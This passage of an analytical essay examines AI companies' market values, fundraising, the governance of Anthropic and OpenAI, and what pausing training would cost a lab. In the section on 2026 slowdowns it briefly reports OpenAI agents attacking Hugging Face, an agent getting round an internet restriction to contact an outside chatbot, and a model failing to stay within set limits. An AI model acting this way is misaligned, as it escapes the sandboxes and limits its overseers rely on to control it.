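| If the news destroyed this much of Nvidia's AI value | AI part of Nvidia's value |
|---|---|
| 17% | $3.5 trillion (all of it) |
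| 25% | $2.4 trillion (68%) |
| 50% | $1.2 trillion (34%) |
| 100% | $0.59 trillion (17%) |

The fall therefore implies that at least $590 billion of Nvidia's value depended on AI that morning, if DeepSeek was the whole cause and investors did not overreact. They may well have overreacted, since Nvidia recovered about $260 billion of the loss the next day. Researchers who study such events also subtract the whole market's movement. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% that day, and if Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the part of the fall specific to Nvidia was nearer $490 billion. But DeepSeek was also the main reason the index fell, so this correction removes part of DeepSeek's effect.

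News about AI can also push companies in opposite directions. On the day Nvidia lost $590 billion in market value, Apple's shares rose by about 3% and Meta's by about 2%, because cheap models are good for companies that use them. Adding up the changes across the nine firms would therefore understate how much of their value depended on AI, since some gains would cancel out losses.

Later falls are even harder to interpret. Alphabet's market value fell by about $500 billion in one day in late October 2026, after it published its results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) mentions the company's spending and negative cash flow, but also search revenue growth slowing from 17% to 12%. People who saw an AI summary clicked through to other sites on only 8% of visits. Investors may therefore have doubted that AI would earn enough to cover the cost of its data centres, or feared that AI was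 working well enough to damage search advertising.

Nvidia's loss of about $281 billion in market value in early December had little to do with AI news. Mint reports that the company delayed a quarterly filing because of weaknesses in its internal controls. Large falls in Nvidia's shares therefore don't always reflect investors' views of AI.

None of these methods gives a reliable total for the nine firms. The evidence is strongest for Nvidia, which already gets most of its revenue from AI, and weakest for Apple. Several trillion dollars seems a safe estimate of the total, but the first method's $18 trillion is too high because it includes nearly everything else that has gone well for these firms since 2022.

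### What market value can pay for

A company cannot spend its market value, just as Alder could not spend its valuation. When Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day, its shareholders lost money, but its bank balance did not change.

Even when most of a company's shares can be traded, few change hands on any one day. On 25 November investors traded 18.6 million Meta shares, worth about $11 billion, or 0.7% of the company. Meta's market value that day was the share price, $610, multiplied by the total number of shares. If everyone tried to sell at once, there would not be enough buyers at that price.

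A high market value makes it easier to raise money, most directly by selling new shares. If a company worth V raises an amount R at its current share price, the new shareholders own R ÷ (V + R) of it. The table shows this fraction for a company raising $100 billion, using the values for 19 November and counting only Anthropic's existing shares.

| Company | Value before the sale | Share owned by the new investors |
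|---|---|---|
| Apple | $5.1 trillion | 1.9% |
| Alphabet | $3.3 trillion | 2.9% |
| Meta | $1.6 trillion | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | 7.1% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 7.4% |

So a leading lab has to sell about two and a half times as large a stake as Alphabet does to raise the same sum, assuming the sale doesn't lower the share price. The ratio of 8.3 greatly overstates this disadvantage because it uses the combined value of all nine firms. The disadvantage is far worse for small companies. Nebius, a specialist cloud company, plans to invest $40–45 billion in 2027, which is more than its market value. If it raised that money by selling new shares at the current price, the buyers would own more than half of the company.

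Even a very valuable company can't always sell shares when it wants to. Meta's $95 billion share plan equals only about 6% of what the company is worth, yet almost two thirds of it is on hold. That $60 billion depends on new non-voting shares, which shareholders have sued to stop. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that Meta will not issue them before the end of a trial that begins in April 2027. Meta has offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares, together with preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. It sold the ordinary shares through forward sale agreements, in which banks generally borrow existing shares and sell them immediately, and the company receives cash only when it delivers new shares later.

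Market value also supports borrowing, though less directly. Lenders mainly want to know whether a company's cash flow will cover its interest and repayments. A high share price reassures them because the company could sell shares to repay a loan if its cash flow fell, but it doesn't guarantee good credit. After Nvidia delayed its filing, the rating agency S&P put the company on a watchlist for a possible downgrade, even though it was still worth about $3.4 trillion.

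Companies can pay for acquisitions with their own shares. SpaceX bought xAI this way, so it did not need to find $250 billion in cash. SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the cost, because they now own a smaller percentage of the combined company than they did of SpaceX.

Staff accept shares as pay for the same reason, which lets the company keep its cash for computing. The value of that pay depends on the share price. Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, sold 629 shares for about $445,000 on 19 October and the same number for about $377,000 on 23 November. A company whose share price falls like this has to award more shares to offer the same pay, which dilutes its other shareholders. A lab whose share price is rising fast can award fewer, and can compete with firms several times its size for researchers.

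### Apple and Alphabet

Apple has the highest market value of any company, and therefore the most capacity to finance AI, but it uses very little of that capacity and isn't leading AI development. It was worth $5.1 trillion in November 2026, yet its capex was only about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, which Amazon spends in a little over two weeks. Apple could raise $100 billion by selling less than 2% of itself, but it has instead been spending about $90 billion a year buying back its own shares.

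Apple's value rose partly because investors had doubts about AI spending. Kitson (2026), in *Apple once again the world’s most valuable company with $5tn valuation*, reports that Apple overtook Nvidia in late October as investors grew sceptical about the cost of AI and looked for something more stable. Three weeks later, CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation* described Apple as less exposed to AI than its rivals. When investors move money from Nvidia to Apple, the nine firms' total market value stays much the same, but the amount staked on AI falls. Leaving Apple out of the comparison lowers the November ratio from 8.3 to 6.6.

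Alphabet is hard to classify for a different reason. It is both an AI developer and a large technology firm. It trains the Gemini models, sells its own AI chips, rents computing to Anthropic and owns part of Anthropic, which competes with it for customers. Its chip sales could reach $75 billion in 2027, according to reports cited by Business Standard. If Anthropic grew more slowly, Alphabet would lose some cloud revenue and its stake would be worth less, but Gemini might gain users. Alphabet's market value combines these effects, so it can't show whether investors expect Alphabet to do best as Anthropic's supplier, shareholder or rival.

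Alphabet also shows how little a large fall in market value can matter to a very rich company. At July's value of $4.36 trillion, raising its planned $85 billion would have given new investors 1.9% of the company. At November's $3.3 trillion, it would give them 2.5%, which is about a third more but still a small stake.

The gap depends heavily on whether Alphabet counts as a lab. Counting it as one lowers the November ratio from 8.3 to 3.5, and adding Meta and SpaceX to the labs as well lowers it to 1.9.

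## Who controls the labs and the spending

The companies that have put the most money into Anthropic and OpenAI have almost no say in who runs them. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft cannot appoint any OpenAI directors even though it owns more than a fifth of the company. This weakens the argument from capital, which assumes that whoever has the most capital controls the pace of AI development.

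Control over a lab's pace can come from votes, legal duties or dependence. Shareholders with votes can choose directors, who can replace a chief executive whose pace they dislike. Legal duties determine whose interests directors must consider. Anyone who can withhold something the lab needs, such as chips, cash or skilled staff, also has power over it, so investors can have power without votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

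Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing also describes five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control almost completely.

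| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
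| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders most of their power. They also own ordinary Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the seven founders control about 61% of the general vote while owning about 10% of the company.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new shares cannot dilute the Class F vote. If Anthropic doubled its number of shares to pay for computing, the founders would own a smaller part of the company but would still cast at least 50.1% of the vote. A founder can also give away 98% of their shares and keep a say, which matters because all seven have pledged most of their wealth to charity.

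Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If they have no majority, the share follows the split in the Class A votes. So if one founder left and the other six divided three against three, public investors could decide the vote. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot change the result of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". Investors still bought the shares, and such terms are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about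 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little financial reason to insist on votes.

### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance profit against the public interest when their decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic. The trust did not start with a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written in part by Anthropic's outside lawyers, described a power that would grow over time.

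The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. This description fits the trustees' careers, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may still be good judges of when a company is taking too much risk.

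Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust's power comes from electing and removing its own directors. Boards normally choose the chief executive, so those directors could replace him if they voted together. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only through its directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic did have to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

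Accounts differ on how secure the trust's majority is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that shareholders elect three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust elects the other four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says the trust elects only three directors on its own. It nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee has to agree, and the founders are expected to control that committee. If this is right, the founders could keep the trust from filling the seat that gives it a majority.

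Anthropic is using a Nasdaq exemption to put one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which says "controlled companies" are exempt from the rule that these committees be independent. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

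### Who could order or reverse a pause

Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to stop a training run. They can influence such a decision mostly by choosing directors, so formal power over a pause at Anthropic looks roughly like this:

| Who | Could they order a pause? | Could they block or reverse one? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as chief executive | Yes | Yes, unless the board overrules him |
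| A majority of the board | Yes, and it can replace him if he refuses | Yes |
| The trust | Only by electing directors who want one | Only by electing directors who oppose it |
| The founders together | Only through their directors and managers | Yes, if they win over the board or overrule the trust |
| Public shareholders | No | No, though they can sue or sell |
| Amazon and Google | No | Not by voting |

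If Amodei stopped a large training run for six months and the share price halved, every outside investor could vote against him at the next election of directors and they would still lose. He would have to persuade the board, most of whose members were chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company.

With all four of the trust's board seats filled, its directors could outvote the other three and order the pause even if Amodei refused. But one of the trust's seats was empty in early October, so the vote could have been tied at three. Loops found that under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Amodei could have blocked the pause. Anthropic may have changed that rule when it rewrote its charter for the listing.

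The founders might also try to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. Loops found no such mechanism in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving this power to the founders and employees acting together. On that reading, the company's own people could get rid of the trust, whereas the earlier worry was that investors might do so to protect their profits.

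Even the ordinary process for making safety decisions is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on matters such as whether to release a dangerous model. A trust with a board majority could impose such a requirement, but until it does, managers may decide before any director hears of the matter.

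### Protection from investors, or freedom for the founders

Defenders of this structure can point to decisions that a company under shareholder pressure might not have made. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, so anyone who bought shares after reading the warning would find it hard to object to a pause.

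Delaware judges accept a public benefit corporation's balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. A six-month pause for safety reasons should easily pass that test.

A decision by Anthropic to carry on rather than slow down should also survive a legal challenge, which is the main reason to doubt that the company's legal structure binds its founders to anything. People whom Anthropic's models might harm cannot sue to enforce the required balance between profit and other interests. Shareholders can, and at a listed company $2 million of shares is enough to bring a case. A campaign group could afford that, but it would have to show that no sensible director could have approved the company's decision.

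Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Head Topics' report that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as central to the business.

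The critics are right that nothing in Anthropic's structure makes it slow down. But the argument from capital holds only if investors can stop a lab that wants to slow, and Anthropic's investors can't do that by voting. If the company doesn't slow down, its leaders will have chosen not to, perhaps because they fear losing customers or think a pause by one lab would achieve little.

### OpenAI's foundation

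OpenAI has separated investment from voting control in a different way. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

Stokel-Walker gives the foundation's stake as 26%. That was its share at the reorganisation, and OpenAI has since sold new shares to investors. If the foundation bought none, its stake has fallen to about 22%, worth $276 billion at the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. By the same calculation, Microsoft holds about 23%, but its stake doesn't come with power over the board, as the foundation's does.

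The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order OpenAI to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Public accounts of Anthropic's structure describe no formal check this strong. Such an order still might not slow development, since training could continue while the model is held back.

Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides on releases after an internal group has assessed the risks. The committee would have to intervene against that decision, and several of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher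 who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

The foundation also has a financial reason to want growth. It already holds a stake in OpenAI and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Those shares could fund a great deal of charity, so even a director with no personal stake might hesitate to order a pause.

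### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had already shown that formal control can give a board little real power. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had a clear right to do this and owed shareholders no duty to increase profits.

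Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board. Within three days of Altman's firing, it had offered him a job running a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned and brought him back. They wrote that Microsoft had jobs for all of them. Microsoft also ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Almost everything that made OpenAI valuable could therefore move to Microsoft, even if the directors kept control of the company.

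Venture capital investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman came back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

This is good evidence that votes alone cannot keep a lab's staff from leaving, but it is weaker evidence about a pause. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The directors also gave staff very little explanation. If a chief executive favoured a pause and explained why, employees might well support it, and they would have no popular leader to follow elsewhere.

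The attempt to remove Altman may have made OpenAI less cautious. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that the directors harmed the mission they were meant to protect, since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and some leading researchers left. The paper's author also doubts that the 2025 reorganisation constrains directors any more than the old rules did. The reorganisation gives the safety committee clearer powers, but these would not have stopped 700 people from threatening to leave.

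During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But at the share price of 4 December 2026, Anthropic employees' options and promised shares were worth about $350 billion. Google and Amazon have the computing power to employ them, and Google already runs a frontier lab. If the trust removed Amodei against the founders' wishes, its directors could face a revolt much like the one at OpenAI.

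### Founders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At several of the largest spenders, a few people could also choose to slow down without asking other shareholders. In recent years, Mark Zuckerberg has held about 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held just over half of the votes at Alphabet. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

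Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX plan to invest about $425 billion in 2026, slightly more than half of the total planned by those three companies, Amazon and Microsoft. Four people have the votes to replace the directors who approve that $425 billion. No individual controls Amazon or Microsoft, whose shares carry one vote each.

Founder control makes a slowdown possible, but it also lets a founder who doesn't want one resist pressure from other shareholders. Meta's shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the issue. The activists had been right about the risk but lacked the votes to change the policy.

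These founders are not entirely free either, because they owe legal duties to other shareholders. The lawsuit over Meta's non-voting shares shows that a court can delay even a controlling owner, but courts rarely question ordinary spending decisions. If Zuckerberg halved Meta's AI budget, disappointed investors would probably sell their shares. That would make new capital more expensive for Meta, though the company would also need less of it after the cut.

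### What suppliers can do to a lab that slows

Capital has the most power over a lab through the companies that sell it computing and often also invest in it. These companies can make a slowdown expensive in several ways.

Some of Google's and Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends on the lab's growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon provides its financing in instalments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. A pause that reduced sales or delayed new capacity could therefore hold back the money automatically, without either company having to vote against the pause.

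Debt works in a similar way. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion that Broadcom has offered towards its chip rent, the 9% interest would be added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. With yearly compounding, the debt would reach about $65 billion after five years. This would make a brief drop in income easier to survive, but the company would need much more revenue later.

A threat to withhold computing is less effective against a lab that wants to train less, because a pausing lab needs fewer chips, at least for a while. The threat would become serious if the lab wanted to resume after its supplier had promised the capacity to another customer. SpaceX could be the first supplier to give away capacity this way, since it competes with Anthropic and can end their contract at short notice. PitchBook had already warned that investors would consider Anthropic riskier if it lacked a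 credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029.

Almost half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 also came through the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all offer rival models. They could recommend those models to customers, and if Anthropic's best model were a year old, they might do so simply because the rivals were better.

Anthropic has some power over its suppliers in return, but how much varies widely. Its minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, or about 5% of Amazon's planned capex for 2026, so Amazon could manage without them. SpaceX expects about $37 billion a year from Anthropic once all the capacity is running, or more than two fifths of its total planned investment for 2026. SpaceX would struggle to replace a customer of that size quickly.

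Amazon and Google have another reason to hesitate before cutting off Anthropic's computing, which is that it would damage their own investment. A pause in training would cost Anthropic's suppliers little at first, as long as the company paid its bills. How long they accepted it would depend on whether Anthropic could keep its customers, and the revenue they bring, without a new model.

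## What slowing down costs a lab

Anthropic has enough cash to stop training new models for at least two and a half years if it keeps selling its existing ones. If it also stopped selling those, the money would last about two years. Both figures are rough estimates, but a pause of a few months probably would not threaten the company's survival, though it would slow its growth and shrink its lead over rivals.

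### Training, release and sales

A lab can delay training its next model, hold back a model it has finished, or stop selling access to its models altogether.

| What the lab stops | Revenue | Computing bill | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues, then weakens as rivals improve | Continues, but the chips can serve customers | Every later model arrives late |
| Releasing a finished model | Continues from older models | Continues | Sales of the new model, and some of the lab's lead |
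| Selling | Ends at once | Continues | Customers, some of them for good |

Slowing down hardly changes a lab's computing bill because most of the contracts are fixed. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so a pause today would come too late to reduce next year's payments.

A short training delay might even save a lab money. Anthropic's customers want more computing than it can supply, and in the third quarter it secured $5 billion of extra capacity through short-term deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. This capacity costs much more than the company's long-term contracts. Its total computing bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in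 Q3*. If two thirds of that still went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic could have served its customers without the extra capacity, but only by stopping most of its research.

A lab that holds back a finished model has already paid for the training and gives up the sales, though it can keep developing the next model. Stopping existing sales is the most expensive choice, because customers who leave might not come back.

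A long pause could also lead staff to leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At the share price of 4 December, staff options and promised shares averaged about $66 million per employee, though the distribution must be very uneven. Halving the share price would still leave an average of $33 million, so lost pay alone might not drive people out. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models might leave anyway. Racing can also drive staff away. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

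New capital would become more expensive as well. If Anthropic's first-day value halved, it would have to sell 13.3% of the company instead of 7.1% to raise $100 billion. Borrowing is already fairly expensive. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, just below investment grade.

### How long the money would last

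Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing raised another $117.6 billion, for a total of about $250 billion. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, or $6.75 billion a month.

Anthropic's computing costs can be estimated by assuming that its five largest computing contracts are all running in full. SpaceX's monthly fee is known, and the total for each of the other four contracts can be spread evenly over its term.

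| Cost | Billions of dollars a month | How it is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 3.1 | The fee once all capacity is running |
| Broadcom | 2.7 | $161.2 billion over 60 months |
| Google | 1.4 | $121.3 billion over 88 months |
| Amazon | 0.9 | $110 billion over 120 months |
| Microsoft | 0.6 | $44.9 billion over 79 months |
| Staff and everything else | 1.5 | Third-quarter costs other than computing |
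| Total | 10.2 | |

The $1.5 billion is an estimate of Anthropic's monthly costs other than computing. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion, so its costs were $14.5 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion for computing leaves $4.6 billion, or about $1.5 billion a month. The adjusted profit excludes about $3.1 billion of charges. One of them, a $2 billion charge for matching donations, used no cash, and the estimate assumes the others didn't either.

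The calculation also assumes that Anthropic raises no more money, cancels no contracts, earns no interest, pays no tax, and gets no extra revenue from chips no longer needed for training. It leaves out cash flow since September.

If Anthropic stopped training and its sales stayed the same, it would spend $3.45 billion a month more than it took in. Its cash would last about six years.

Most of this shortfall comes from contracts Anthropic signed expecting to grow. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Its revenue has to rise by about half to cover $10.2 billion a month, and it rose by 47% in the third quarter alone. A pause would leave Anthropic with the bills of a much bigger company after its revenue had stopped growing.

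Sales would not stay flat for six years, though. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. After six months without a release, Anthropic would have no models that new, but that doesn't mean it would lose 80% of its revenue. Many customers use the newest Claude simply because it is available, and would keep using it if nothing replaced it.

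How many customers stayed would depend on the alternatives available. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. If Claude stopped improving, it could therefore face free alternatives of similar quality within six months, and Anthropic would have to cut prices to keep its remaining customers. It had already cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

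The 80% figure can still serve for a pessimistic case, in which all the revenue that depends on new models eventually goes.

| What happens to sales | Monthly shortfall | How long $250 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at $6.75 billion a month | $3.45 billion | 6 years |
| They hold for six months, then fall by 80% over the following year | $3.45 billion, rising to $8.85 billion | 3 years |
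| They hold for six months, then fall by 80% at once | $3.45 billion, then $8.85 billion | 2 years and 8 months |
| Anthropic stops selling on the first day | $10.2 billion | 2 years |

The results are similar under Anthropic's own payment schedule. The company owes $70.7 billion in the first year and then an average of about $9.8 billion a month until the end of 2030. It could go without any sales for about 26 months. With flat sales, it would still have about $66 billion at the end of 2030.

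If Anthropic cancelled its contract with SpaceX and stopped paying from July 2027, flat sales would cover nearly all its remaining costs. With no sales, cancelling could let a pause that began in December 2026 last about 32 months instead of 24.

If Anthropic's directors insisted on keeping a year's computing payments in reserve, about $104 billion, rather than spending all its cash, the company could go without sales for only 14 months, and lenders and suppliers might lose patience sooner.

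The cost of lost growth is harder to estimate. Digitec calculates that Anthropic would take in $200 billion over the next four quarters if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, and $81 billion if sales stayed flat. A year's freeze would therefore cost $119 billion. But Digitec expects growth to slow, and the analyst Jeff Pu puts the December run rate at only about $89 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

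Pu's estimate implies that Anthropic's annualized revenue grows by about $4 billion each month. If all of that growth came from new models, and a six-week delay only pushed it back by six weeks, Anthropic would lose a little under $6 billion of revenue over a year, or about 2% of its cash. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a competitor's better model and stayed with it.

### The slowdowns of 2026

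OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, for periods ranging from two weeks to about four months.

| Date | Lab | What it delayed or stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
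| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

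A second, broader pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got round an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

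OpenAI has not said how much any of this cost. The missing model may have contributed to its disappointing revenue in November, but competition and falling prices may have too. Despite the pauses, it raised money that month at a higher valuation than in March, although it got less than it had wanted.

The only estimate of what Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos comes from Amodei, who wrote on X in October that doing so had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the blog Tech Trenches. He gave no dollar figure. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, while it was still withholding Mythos, so any lost sales are hard to see in its results. The company was also short of computing power at the time, and may not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone even if it had thought a full release was safe.

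Anthropic first disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company told investors that such safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could cost it revenue.

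On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining from November to January, or later if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees, about 2% of its September headcount, to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

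Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one, but the delay covers only part of its work. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be half its lead. But some of that time may not be lost, because Anthropic is using it to improve its training data and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The eventual model may therefore be better than the one it would have started in November.

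The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic much less. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models 48 days later, so a two-week hold would cover 29% of a cycle of that length. Researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement from one model to the next.

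These steps are small, but they go further than Anthropic's earlier statements suggested. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down by itself. Anthropic has now delayed a large training run without waiting for its rivals.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, from $91.88 at the previous close to $106.45. Tech Trenches gives the morning gain, about 7%, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports a price of $98.85.

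MSCI, a company that compiles stock-market indices, was adding Anthropic to its global indices that evening, so index funds had to buy the shares. A rise in the share price therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) had already linked a rise of more than 3% before the market opened to the index addition. Investors traded about 27% more shares than in an average session.

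MSCI's decision doesn't fully explain the rise either. MSCI had announced the addition about ten days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, so other investors had time to buy before it took effect. Joining an index also doesn't always lift a share price. SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*.

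Other factors were also pushing the share price up. The shares had gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, when the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Several banks had just recommended the stock, and Pu's revenue estimate was in the news. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists Amodei's safety proposals among the causes of the rise, saying they calmed some investors. Of MarketBeat's two notes that day, one classed the delay as negative and the other as neutral.

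A daily price change cannot separate the delay's effect from everything else that moved the shares. They would have risen 15.9% if the delay had no effect and everything else raised them by 15.9%, but also if the delay lowered them by 5% and everything else raised them by 22%. The rise is evidence only against a very large negative reaction to the delay.

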